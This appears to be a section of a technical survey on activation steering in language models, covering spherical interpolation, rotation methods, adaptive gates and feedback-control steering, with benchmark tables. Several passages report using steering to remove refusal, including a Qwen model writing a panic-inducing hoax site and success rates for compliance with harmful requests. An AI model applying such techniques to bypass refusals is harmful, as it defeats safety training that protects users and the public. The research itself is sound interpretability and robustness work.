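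A concept direction depends heavily on the examples used to derive it, as work on warmth shows. Ogasawara and colleagues found few training activations that were both warm and free of sycophancy, even after orthogonalisation. They also tried to keep cold answers from being systematically shorter than warm ones, but word count still predicted the labels, so their warmth direction may partly represent length.

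## Straight lines, arcs and the length of the activation

Interpolating a whole activation blends its content with the target's and also changes its length. A straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the sphere, so a blend of two equally long activations is shorter than either. Several methods avoid this by moving the activation along the sphere's surface.

### How much a blend shrinks

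With θ for the angle between the activation h and the target t, the blend has the squared length

‖h'‖² = (1 − α)²‖h‖² + α²‖t‖² + 2α(1 − α)‖h‖‖t‖ cos θ

If both vectors have length L and the angle between them is θ, their midpoint has length L cos(θ/2). Two vectors of length 10 at right angles therefore have a midpoint of length 7.07, and at 120 degrees the midpoint has length 5. Smaller weights shorten the activation less. At right angles, α = 0.1 gives a length of 9.06. Additive steering usually lengthens the activation. For example, adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 10 gives a length of 14.1.

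Using a mean as the target shortens the activation further, because averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. The squared length of the mean is the average squared length of the activations minus their total variance. If every activation has length 10 and their total variance is 36, the mean has length 8, so even α = 1 leaves the activation a fifth too short.

*Lost in Interpolation* (Nigam, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle in a related case, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. The model blends the vector for "masked" with an average of the vectors for its best guesses, and the two are about 73 degrees apart. A midpoint would have about 80% of the original length, but the weight learned for straight blends was only about 0.03, which shortens the vector by roughly 2%. Replacing the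 straight blend with an arc still raised MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, by 28% to 56%. Nigam and colleagues changed how the model averages its guesses at the same time, so the arc may not account for all of the improvement.

### What normalisation corrects

Transformers already contain a step that removes differences in length. Before each attention and feed-forward part, models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned number g:

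normalised h = g ⊙ h / RMS(h)

Halving every entry of h also halves RMS(h), so h / RMS(h) stays the same. Changing only the activation's length therefore doesn't change the input to the part of the model that reads it.

However, the residual stream keeps the shorter vector, and each part adds its output to that vector. If the next part adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to the activation, it turns an activation of length 10 by 11 degrees but one of length 5 by 22 degrees. Shortening an activation therefore gives later layers more influence over its direction, and lengthening it gives them less. Vu and Nguyen (2025) write in *Angular Steering* that RMSNorm makes any earlier edit effectively length-preserving, but this is true only of the input to the next part. Normalisation also does not correct an edit that turned the activation in a harmful direction.

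Activations grow longer with depth, but at any one layer their lengths are similar. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured the lengths at the last token in four models and found standard deviations of only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, found that the average lengths for true and false answers differ by less than 1%, so length is a weak indicator of whether an answer is true. These measurements don't show whether a model works well at lengths it rarely produces, which needs a separate test.

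### Moving along the arc

Spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, is a formula from computer animation that moves along the surface of the sphere at a constant rate. Let ĥ and t̂ be the activation and the target, each divided by its own length. Then

slerp(ĥ, t̂, α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) / sin θ] ĥ + [sin(αθ) / sin θ] t̂

The result has length 1, and multiplying it by ‖h‖ restores the activation's original length. A weight of α rotates the activation by exactly αθ. When the two vectors are at right angles and α = 0.5, both coefficients are 0.707, compared with 0.5 in the straight blend.

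A simpler alternative is to take the straight blend of ĥ and t̂ and rescale it to the original length. The blend always lies in the plane of the two vectors, so rescaling puts it back on the same arc. Nigam and colleagues say that it leaves the arc, but Ricci, Biondi and Pernici (2026), in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations*, prove that the two methods reach exactly the same directions. They differ in how far a given weight turns the vector. For the rescaled blend, the angle τ from the starting direction satisfies

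tan τ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

| Angle between the vectors | Midpoint length, straight blend of two vectors of length 10 | Turn at α = 0.25, rescaled blend | Turn at α = 0.25, slerp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 8.66 | 13.9° | 15° |
| 90° | 7.07 | 18.4° | 22.5° |
| 120° | 5.00 | 19.1° | 30° |
| 170° | 0.87 | 4.9° | 42.5° |

Anyone who knows θ can convert between the two. A slerp weight of α corresponds to a straight-blend weight of

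sin(αθ) / [sin((1 − α)θ) + sin(αθ)]

For two vectors of equal length at right angles, a slerp weight of 0.25 gives the same direction as a linear interpolation weight of 0.293. Ricci and colleagues used both methods to combine search queries from an old and a new image-and-text model, and found that the search results were almost identical in quality along the whole path. Slerp's advantage is that a given weight rotates every input by the same fraction of its angle to the target.

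Rescaling works this way only if both vectors have the same length before the blend. If h and t are at right angles and have lengths 10 and 5, their straight midpoint is 26.6 degrees from h, rather than the 45 degrees it would be if their lengths were equal. This matters for targets that are means, because they tend to be short.

Restoring the length also doesn't restore the original content's share of the activation, because rescaling the straight-line midpoint multiplies its h and t components by the same factor.

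*GGSS* (2026) compared straight and arc-shaped updates for reducing bias in vision-language models, under otherwise matched conditions. In models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, the difference was within sampling noise. In the 12-billion-parameter Pixtral, arcs reduced bias more, and straight updates lowered scores on a test of general ability by 6.3 points, while arcs did not lower them. At full strength, a rescaled straight update made 72 of 80 replies unreadable. Rescaled straight updates and arcs reach the same directions, so the failure probably happened because the setting turned the activations too far, and a lower setting might have avoided it.

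### Nearly opposite vectors

If h and t point in opposite directions, the straight blend passes through zero and has no direction to rescale there. Slerp also fails, because it divides by sin θ, which is zero. Infinitely many equally short arcs join two opposite points, just as every meridian joins the North Pole to the South Pole, so there is no unique shortest arc to follow.

Close to this point the arc exists but is unstable, because a tiny change in h can move it to a completely different meridian. The rescaled blend has the further problem that nearly all of its turning happens near the midpoint. For vectors 170 degrees apart, raising the blend weight from 0.45 to 0.55 turns the result by 98 degrees, whereas slerp turns it by 17.

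Nearly identical vectors also make sin θ close to zero. Nigam and colleagues handle them by switching to a rescaled straight blend, which is accurate when the arc is very short. No such substitute exists for opposite vectors, because the formula does not determine which route to take. Opposite vectors are probably rare in practice, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

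### Rotating within a fixed plane

Angular Steering rotates activations within one plane, which is the same for every input. Vu and Nguyen demonstrate it mainly on refusal. At two places in every layer, they subtract the mean activation on 512 harmless instructions from the mean on 416 harmful ones. Each subtraction gives a direction, and the one most similar to all the others becomes the plane's first axis, u. The second axis, w, comes from the main way these directions vary between layers.

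Write p for the part of the activation that lies in the plane and r for its length. Steering to an angle φ gives

h' = h − p + r(cos φ · u + sin φ · w)

The rule sets the activation's angle within the plane instead of turning it a fraction of the way to the target, so the original angle in that plane doesn't affect the result. The part of the activation outside the plane stays the same, and so does its total length. Vu and Nguyen apply the rule just after the normalisation steps, so it edits the input to each model component, and the residual stream changes only through those components' outputs.

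The activation can be rotated by any angle up to a full circle. When asked for a hoax website designed to cause panic, Qwen2.5-7B refused at 20 degrees and described a fictional example at 100. At 200 degrees it started to write the site, and at 300 it offered a responsible website instead.

Vu and Nguyen describe addition and directional ablation as special cases of rotation. If the activation's length is held fixed, addition turns the activation toward the concept direction by less than 180 degrees, and ablation turns it until it is at right angles to that direction. But these turns take place in the plane containing h and the concept direction, which is different for each activation, so a single fixed plane can't reproduce them in general.

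The fixed plane also limits how strongly the method can steer. If an activation has length 10 but its component in the plane has length 2, its concept score (the cosine of its angle to the concept direction) cannot exceed 0.2. Turning the whole activation toward the concept direction can raise the score to 1.

### Rotating toward a concept direction

Spherical Steering uses slerp to turn each activation toward the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers, then restores the activation's original length. A gate uses the activation itself to set the fraction of the angle to turn, so activations already close to the target turn less or not at all.

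The target here is a direction, whereas most targets discussed so far have been points. Subtracting one mean from the other removes most of what all texts share, so ordinary text is unlikely to produce an activation in that direction.

In the earlier politeness example, activation A is (2, 6), the mean of the polite texts is (10, 5), and the politeness direction is (1, 0). Interpolating fully toward the mean gives (10, 5). Rotating A halfway toward the direction gives (5.1, 3.7), and rotating it fully gives (6.3, 0). Because rotation keeps the length fixed, increasing the politeness coordinate shrinks the content coordinate, which moves toward zero instead of toward its usual value of 5. After full rotation, the activations of different inputs differ only in length. Adding the politeness direction to A would have left the content coordinate at 6.

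Stronger rotation should therefore make a model's answers less specific, as You and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA. The setting in the table scales the gate, so it is an upper limit on the fraction of the angle turned.

| Setting | Multiple-choice accuracy | Truthful answers | Informative answers | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2% |
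| 0.4 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 96.5% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% | 54.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 93.6% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

At the highest setting, the model rarely says anything false because its answers contain almost no information. Multiple-choice accuracy keeps rising up to that setting, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

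The method did well in the original study with better-chosen settings. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, it raised the combined score for written answers from 48.2% to 54.6%, compared with 49.7% for Contrastive Activation Addition. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the score from 74.4% to 77.8%, while addition lowered it to 68.0%. Its lead over addition was larger in multiple choice, at 8 to 13 points.

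Dalili and colleagues later ran both methods on four models, with less favourable results for Spherical Steering. It had the higher combined score on Llama 3.1 8B (63.5% against 61.0%), roughly tied on Falcon-7B, and scored lower on Mistral-7B (60.8% against 63.2%) and Qwen2.5-7B (61.4% against 67.7%). On Qwen it did worse than no steering. Evidently, rotating toward a direction does not reliably improve on addition.

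These comparisons also mix two differences, since rotation both keeps the length constant and adapts the size of the turn to each activation. Aparin and Gaintseva point out that addition gives exactly the same direction as Spherical Steering if its coefficient is chosen separately for each token to reach the same concept score. Only the length then differs, so comparing the two methods tests the effect of length alone.

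### Choosing where on the sphere to land

Many points on the sphere have the same concept score, just as many places on Earth share a latitude. Slerp moves the activation to the nearest point with the target score. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the nearest point may not be the safest, because the same amount of movement can disturb some features more than others. The paper's method is called COAST.

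For a feature with direction f, the collateral change is f·(x − h), the amount by which steering from h to x alters the activation's coordinate along f. COAST defines damage as the average squared change over all features other than the target:

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ determines how heavily a change in each direction is penalised. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ as the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. This penalises changes more heavily in directions where activations are usually large. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), which edits activations with either COAST or addition, defines the resulting task as finding the vector that minimises the weighted change while keeping the original length and having the chosen concept score. In both papers, α denotes this score, not an interpolation weight.

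COAST starts at the slerp point and takes small steps around the circle of latitude, each in the direction that reduces damage fastest. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the concept direction is the third axis, and the chosen score is 0.6. Slerp gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). If changes along the first axis do nine times as much damage as equal changes along the second, COAST moves to about (0.57, 0.56, 0.6). This lowers the damage from 0.155 to 0.065, even though the new point is farther from the original activation in ordinary distance. Both damage figures leave out the change along the concept axis, which is the same for the two points.

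When COAST penalizes changes equally in every direction, it stays at the slerp point. Slerp also minimizes the largest possible change to any feature orthogonal to the concept.

How often activations use a direction is only a proxy for how much the model's output depends on it. The average of hhᵀ also includes the large offset that all activations share, so much of the protection probably goes to that offset. Nguyen and colleagues support their measure by reporting that accuracy falls as damage rises, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on six tests. But they produced the data points by varying the steering strength. Stronger steering both raises damage and lowers accuracy, so plain distance would probably correlate with accuracy too.

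The experiments steered four models to comply with harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests the models complied with and their accuracy on six short tests of general ability, both averaged over steering angles from 0 to 180 degrees.

| Model | Success, slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
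| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The differences are small and do not always favor COAST. Its most consistent gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it led on all four models by 0.3 to 2.3 points, though that test had only 100 questions. Nguyen and colleagues say that COAST should in theory do at least as well as slerp, and they attribute the exceptions to step sizes that were too large. However, the theory guarantees only less damage by their own measure, which does not necessarily lead to better answers.

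COAST's advantage over the other methods was much larger. Its success rate was up to 30% higher than Angular Steering's, and its accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of addition at the same success rate. On Gemma-2-9B, the model lost 10% to 20% of its accuracy when addition succeeded on 30% to 40% of requests, while Angular Steering never reached 10% success. Slerp performed almost as well as COAST on average, so most of this advantage probably comes from turning each activation to a chosen angle at constant length, which both methods do. The damage matrix seems to improve performance little, though using it made COAST less than 1.5% slower than slerp at generating text.

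### Paths that bend

An arc on a sphere is still a generic path that doesn't account for where real activations lie. Goodfire's *manifold steering* argues that a path should follow the curved shape of the model's representations. Two methods from 2026 compute the path from data step by step.

COBRAS, from Dalili and colleagues, begins with samples of desired and undesired activations. Its theory comes from the Schrödinger bridge, a form of optimal transport with randomness. If particles start out distributed like the undesired activations and drift at random over the sphere, the bridge is the smallest change to their random motion that makes them end up distributed like the desired ones.

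In practice, COBRAS solves a simpler problem that matches the two sets of samples, favouring pairs that are close together, and uses the solution to weight them. Steering an activation then takes these steps:

1. Average the directions from the activation toward the desired samples, giving more weight to nearby ones.
2. Subtract a similar average of the directions toward the undesired samples.
3. Move a short distance along the arc in the resulting direction.
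4. Recompute the direction from the new position and repeat.

The path can bend because the direction changes at each step, and it has no endpoint fixed in advance. On TruthfulQA, COBRAS had the highest average combined score on all four models. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 68.1%, against 63.5% for Spherical Steering and 51.0% for Linear-AcT, but on Falcon and Qwen it led the next best method by half a point or less. When COBRAS and Spherical Steering used the same gate on Llama, the gap between them shrank from 4.6 points to 1.9.

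Replacing the sphere with flat geometry made COBRAS worse, which is some evidence that the curved space helps. The method slows generation by 32%. Using a quarter of the samples and only two steps reduces the slowdown to 7%, but performance drops by 1.8 points.

In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) place the target in a different space. They train a small network to compress the activations for all the tokens so far into a summary of 128 numbers, from which a second network can predict the next summary. They group these summaries into clusters, which tend to match phases of reasoning such as checking an answer or recalling a formula.

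The method steers by calculating how each entry of the current activation affects the summary's alignment with a chosen cluster centre, then moving the activation a short way in the direction that increases this alignment fastest. Many different activations have nearly the same summary, so the target leaves most of the activation's details open, whereas interpolating toward a mean activation would determine all of them.

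When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, GPT-OSS-20B normally added them one at a time. When steered toward the cluster for recalling formulas, it used n(n + 1)/2. In a broader test on 33 prompts, steering toward a cluster for resolving ambiguity produced the expected behaviour in 30. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many separate features) produced it in 20, despite more tuning. This comparison does not show whether a difference of means or slerp would have done as well.

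The method could not make the model do something it was unlikely to do without steering. For the sum from 1 to 61, the model used the formula under every intervention, even when it was steered toward the clusters for adding step by step.

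## Setting the interpolation weight

Once the target and the path to it are chosen, setting the weight α involves deciding how far to move each activation, at which layers, at which tokens and for which inputs. Maraia and colleagues, for instance, steer every input at five or six layers and increase the weight over the course of the syllogism. Using the same α at one token in one layer would be a much smaller intervention.

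Interpolation weights and additive steering strengths can both range from 0 to 1, but they measure different things. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, the additive methods add a vector whose length is a chosen fraction of the activation's own length. An interpolation weight is instead a fraction of the gap between the activation and the target. If that gap is a tenth of the activation's length, a setting of 0.5 moves the activation ten times as far by addition as by interpolation, so comparing the two methods at equal settings means little. Activation Transport has a natural default weight of 1, which is full transport, but most targets have no such default.

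### Sweeping on a validation set

Researchers usually choose the weight by trying several on validation data, which is kept separate from the final test data. The weight with the strongest intended effect could ruin the text, so they also need to limit side effects. For example, they might rule out every weight that raises perplexity by more than 5%, then choose the most effective of the rest.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes a two-stage sweep that chooses both the layer and the strength. The researchers first try strengths from −1 to 1 at each layer and keep the layer where the effect varies most. They then sweep that layer in finer steps and discard any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. This takes much less compute than testing every combination, but it can miss groups of layers that work well together. The 80% limit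 rules out settings that stop the model from following instructions, but it may not rule out those that make it get more facts wrong.

Herbster and colleagues track both the activations and the text during a sweep. On Qwen3.6-27B, the normally behaved model wrote far longer replies than the steered one, so they compare activations over only the first 50 tokens. Otherwise, a difference in length could look like an effect of steering.

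Choosing the weight on the same data used to report the score inflates that score. Suppose ten weights all have a true accuracy of 70%. With 200 test questions, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. If the ten errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would average about 75%. In practice, all the weights are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. It still favours the tuned method over an unsteered model, which has only one score. Testing the chosen weight on fresh data removes the bias.

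### Searching for a steerable interval

Ogasawara and colleagues calibrate the scale separately for each trait. They add c times the difference of means for many values of c and record f(c), how strongly the model prefers the answer that shows the trait. They then look for the interval from A to B, containing 0, that minimises

loss = ½(|f_min − f(A)| + |f_max − f(B)|) + γ[1 − (f(B) − f(A))/(B − A)]

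f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest scores in the whole sweep. The first term is small when the scores at the ends of the interval are close to these extremes, and the second favors a steep rise between the ends. The best value of γ was 0.1, though values up to 0.3 gave similar intervals.

For power-seeking, the curve is flat below about c = −0.6, peaks near 0.5 and then falls. The search would choose the interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.5 and relabel its ends −1 and 1. To see why it stops at −0.6, suppose that f is −2.1 at c = −1, −2.0 at −0.6 and 3.0 at 0.5. The interval from −1 to 0.5 includes both extremes and has a loss of −0.24. The interval from −0.6 to 0.5 narrowly misses the minimum, but the curve is steeper over it, so its loss is lower, at about −0.30.

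After relabelling, a setting of 1 adds only half the difference of means. A single linear conversion also maps a setting of 0 to the interval's midpoint, −0.05, which pushes slightly away from power-seeking. For the paper's other example, an interval from −0.8 to 1.3, a setting of 0 would add a quarter of the difference of means.

Ogasawara and colleagues fit the interval on training data and plotted the rescaled curves on held-out data. They also tested the search on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with two-option questions about social bias (BBQ), toxicity (ToxiGen) and truthfulness. The table shows how often the model preferred the desired answer.

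| Method | BBQ | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| Addition, original scale | 48.0% | 47.0% | 43.5% |
| Addition, searched interval | 59.0% | 81.0% | 54.0% |
| Setting the coordinate | 72.0% | 96.0% | 84.0% |

The search undid much of the damage from addition but never made addition better than no steering. This is odd because the search favours an upper end close to the highest score and could have chosen c = 0. Either the chosen strength did not work as well on new questions, or the average preference rose while the share of desired answers fell.

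The loss also depends only on the two ends of the interval, so it doesn't reflect any rise and fall in between. It doesn't measure fluency or any other side effect either, so a strength that produces strong preferences between answer letters could still produce poor text.

### Keeping activations typical

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use the model's activations to set the steering strength. They collect last-token activations from prompts on which the model already behaves as desired, and measure each one's distance from the mean. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the activations vary little. The limit on this distance, ε, is set so that 95% of the collected activations fall within it. Because such distances are unreliable in thousands of dimensions, they first compress the activations to a few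 main directions that retain 40% of the variance.

The method then adds the largest multiple of the steering vector that keeps the activation within the limit. Let z be the compressed activation's deviation from the desired mean and w the compressed steering vector, both rescaled so that ordinary length equals Mahalanobis distance. The condition ‖z + cw‖² ≤ ε² is quadratic in c, and its larger solution is

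c = [−z·w + √((z·w)² − ‖w‖²(‖z‖² − ε²))] / ‖w‖²

If no multiple brings the activation within the limit, the number under the square root is negative. The method then drops the square-root term, which gives the multiple that brings the activation as close to the limit as possible.

In the politeness example, suppose 95% of polite texts score between 6 and 14. The method sets c = 2 for activation A, which starts at 2, and c = 1 for B, which starts at 8, so both end at 14. For an activation at 17, it sets c = −0.5, which moves the activation back to 14. The method therefore moves activations to the upper edge of the normal range, whereas interpolation moves them toward the centre.

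The same limit would not constrain interpolation toward the desired mean. Interpolation multiplies the activation's distance from the mean by 1 − α, so a higher weight always makes the activation more typical by this measure. At α = 1 the distance is zero, but every input has the same activation. Measuring typicality can therefore detect overshooting but not the loss of differences between inputs.

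Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models. They steered only at layers where the steering vector separated the two classes with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) above 0.7. For written replies, they used three tasks: refusal, hallucination and a preference for short-term reward. The steering score in the table is the share of undesired replies that steering corrects or, when negative, the share of desired replies it spoils. The figures are averages over the models and tasks.

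| Method | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

The adaptive method's advantage over fixed coefficients was mostly on the hallucination and short-term reward tasks. On refusal, a fixed coefficient of 1 did almost as well (0.84 against 0.86) with lower perplexity. Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed coefficients and did not tune them for each task, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from adapting the strength to each activation.

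The comparison with MERA is harder to interpret. MERA adds just enough of the steering vector to raise an activation's coordinate to a threshold, and adds nothing if the coordinate has already reached it. On refusal, MERA produced broken text, with a perplexity of 27.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. But Vogels and colleagues calibrated the threshold on a spam-detection task and reused it for every other task, so the threshold may have caused the broken text.

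In-Distribution Steering can also fail. Compression discards 60% of the variance, so an edit could be abnormal in a direction that the distance doesn't measure. The reference activations come from the ends of prompts, but the method also steers reply tokens, whose activations may have a different normal range. An activation can also be typical of polite text in general but wrong for the sentence in progress.

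### Gates for unfamiliar prompts

Different inputs may need different strengths. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that, in a simplified language model, the additive steering strength at which a token's probability peaks usually depends on the context. Some inputs, such as a mathematics problem given to a model steered for truthfulness, may need no steering.

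COBRAS, the bridge method of Dalili and colleagues, includes a support gate for this purpose. The gate compares the activation at the prompt's last token with the desired and undesired samples used to fit the method. Its support score is high when the activation lies close to both sets. Let r be the fraction of reference prompts with better support than the current one. The gate is

g = min{1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)}

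where p is a chosen cutoff. With p = 0.7, steering has full strength for the best-supported 70% of prompts. A prompt with worse support than 85% of the references gets half strength, and one with worse support than all of them gets none. The model keeps the same gate value for the whole reply. A separate factor weakens steering on activations that already point in the desired direction.

Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler gate from the distance to the undesired samples, which works with any steering method. If the method would change h to h̃, the gated result is

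h' = h + g(h̃ − h)

This interpolates toward the other method's output with weight g. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B when the methods steer toward truthfulness. The first score is the share of TruthfulQA answers that are both true and informative. GSM8K and MMLU test whether steering harms unrelated abilities.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
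| Contrastive Activation Addition | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Same, with distance gate | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| Spherical Steering | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |
| Same, with distance gate | 61.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% |
| Ungated COBRAS | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| Same, with support gate | 64.8% | 48.6% | 61.6% |

These recoveries are large and come with only a small loss of truthfulness, but they happen because the gate turns steering off. With p = 0.7, the support gate averaged 7% on GSM8K and 0% on MMLU. Both benchmarks use different prompt formats from TruthfulQA, so the gate may partly detect the format. On two sets of factual questions in the TruthfulQA format, the gate averaged 50% and 31%.

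The distance gate is sensitive to calibration. Its reference radius is a percentile of the distances between the undesired samples. Raising this from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile improved COBRAS's TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but cut GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. Dalili and colleagues attribute the problem to calibrating the radius on questions with answers attached but applying the gate to prompts alone, which lie farther away. The support gate uses reference prompts and changes more gradually. With this gate, GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.6% as p rose from 0.6 to 0.9.

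Both gates measure whether a prompt resembles the data, not whether it needs steering, so an unfamiliar prompt that leads the model to a false answer gets little steering. The gates also can't respond to anything that happens after the reply begins.

### Backtracking after a mistake

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, decide during the reply whether to steer and how strongly. They train probes on the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units within the attention part of a layer) and keep the 24 that best separate true from false answers. After each new token, the probes estimate the probability that the reply has gone wrong. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with steering. The steering strength is the estimated probability times a constant.

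On TruthfulQA with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the unsteered model gave true and informative answers at a combined score of 66.5%. Variants of the method show which parts matter:

| Variant | Written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.6% | 48.7% |
| Same strength whenever the probes find a problem | 82.1% | 43.0% |
| Same strength for every reply | 76.1% | 38.3% |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6% | 41.9% |
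| No backtracking | 62.1% | 35.0% |

Without backtracking, the written answers were worse than with no steering. The model may have already written the false statement by the time the probes detect a problem, and steering then affects only the text that follows.

Adapting the strength to the probability helped with multiple choice but not with written answers. One reason may be that the strength can't vary much. Steering starts only when the probability exceeds 0.4 or 0.5, so the strongest edit is at most about 2.5 times the weakest.

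The method depends on the probes detecting the mistake within ten tokens of its start. Performance on written answers dropped sharply at a threshold of 0.6. Cheng and colleagues suggest excessive intervention may be the cause, but a higher threshold triggers fewer interventions, so missed mistakes are a more likely explanation.

### Steering again and again

Even a small weight adds up over several layers. If nothing else changed the gap between the activation and the target, α = 0.2 at five layers would close 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of it. Closing half the gap over five layers would take a weight of only 0.13 at each.

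The layers in between also move the activation, and they may move it away from the target. If each layer adds an amount d to the gap after the edit, the gap e changes from one layer to the next by

e_(k+1) = (1 − α)e_k + d

Starting from a gap of 10 with α = 0.2 and d = 1, steering closes only 34% of the gap after five layers, leaving 6.6. The gap never falls below d/α = 5, however many layers follow. Layers could instead help by carrying the change further toward the target. The right weight for one layer therefore doesn't determine the right weight for five.

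Weights do not compound across tokens in the same way, because each token has its own activation. But earlier edits influence later tokens through attention and the text already generated. Vogels and colleagues attribute MERA's broken text to this accumulation, because its edits stayed large through successive layers and tokens.

Steering every token may also be unnecessary. *One Token Can Be Enough* tests steering that starts at the last token of the prompt and stops soon afterwards. Across four models and five tasks, steering a short span, sometimes a single token, often kept much of the control of steering throughout and preserved more of the models' general ability. It also influenced the format of a final answer after the model had reasoned at length without further steering.

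Those experiments used addition and COAST. A stronger edit at one token can sometimes make up for weaker edits at several, but interpolation leaves less room for this because the activation reaches the target at α = 1.

### Steering as feedback control

Engineers call a gap that never closes a steady-state error. For example, a heater under proportional control gives less heat as the room nears the chosen temperature and none once it gets there, so in winter the room settles somewhat below that temperature.

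Nguyen and colleagues, in their work on feedback controllers, apply the standard remedy to steering. Let r_k be the target mean minus the source mean at layer k. Their steering vector is

u_k = K_P r_k + K_I (r_0 + … + r_(k−1)) + K_D (r_k − r_(k−1))

The proportional term responds to the present gap. The integral term adds up past gaps, so it grows until it offsets the push from the layers, and it can keep offsetting that push when the present gap is zero. In the example above, it would eventually supply the 1 unit needed at every layer. But this sum can carry the activation past the target, so the derivative term weakens the steering correction when the gap is closing quickly. The method is called PID steering, after the initials of the three terms.

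Nguyen and colleagues prove, under conditions that keep the system stable, that the integral term removes the part of the error that steering can correct. They illustrate this on a randomly initialised model with 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B. Most language models have only a few dozen layers, so a controller has fewer steps in which to settle.

They then added the integral and derivative terms to Mean-AcT and repeated the toxicity test from the Activation Transport study, averaging the results over ten runs. Both versions fit their vectors layer by layer.

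| Model | Method | Toxic | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| | Mean-AcT | 0.68% | 14.92 | 51.8% |
| | PID | 0.51% | 15.22 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| | Mean-AcT | 1.21% | 9.83 | 64.2% |
| | PID | 0.72% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

On Gemma, the improvement in toxicity is smaller than the variation between runs, and perplexity and MMLU are slightly worse. The Llama result is stronger, and two model judges also rated both models' outputs less toxic with PID.

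The extra terms can make the steering vector longer, so some of the improvement may come from stronger steering, which a larger coefficient for Mean-AcT would also provide. In a second experiment, which is less open to this objection, Nguyen and colleagues used PID to compute the directions for Angular Steering, which fixes the size of the edit separately. On five models, PID raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests by 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points compared with using a difference of means, so it probably finds somewhat better directions too. However, PID has three numbers to tune instead of one, and in the paper's sweeps, a large K_I combined with a small K_P made steering unstable.

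The claim that additive steering is proportional control needs qualifying, because r_k is an average gap computed before the model is in use. Mean-AcT uses feedback during fitting, when researchers measure each layer's average gap after steering the earlier layers. Activation Addition doesn't use feedback even at that stage. Once the model is in use, both methods add fixed vectors without measuring anything.

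Interpolation is closer to proportional control, since the update α(t − h) is proportional to the gap between the current activation h and the target t. It also has the same steady-state error, but removing that error would not necessarily be an improvement. An integral term that closed every activation's gap to a fixed target would give every input the same activation at that layer, just as α = 1 does.

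## Whether a halfway activation produces halfway behaviour

Varying the interpolation weight α gradually is useful only if the activations between the original and the target produce intermediate behaviour. Interpolation guarantees that the activation moves evenly as α increases, but the next-token probabilities may not change evenly with it. Even if they do, the text may not change gradually. At α = 0.5, a model steered toward politeness might write mildly polite letters. It might also write very polite letters half the time, or still write ordinary letters every time because the change comes only after α passes 0.6.

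A blend of two representations can be meaningful to a model. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) blends the embeddings of "cats" and "dogs", the vectors that represent the two words before the first layer. Models treat the blend as an animal, but whether they say it meows depends on where it lies between the two embeddings.

### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

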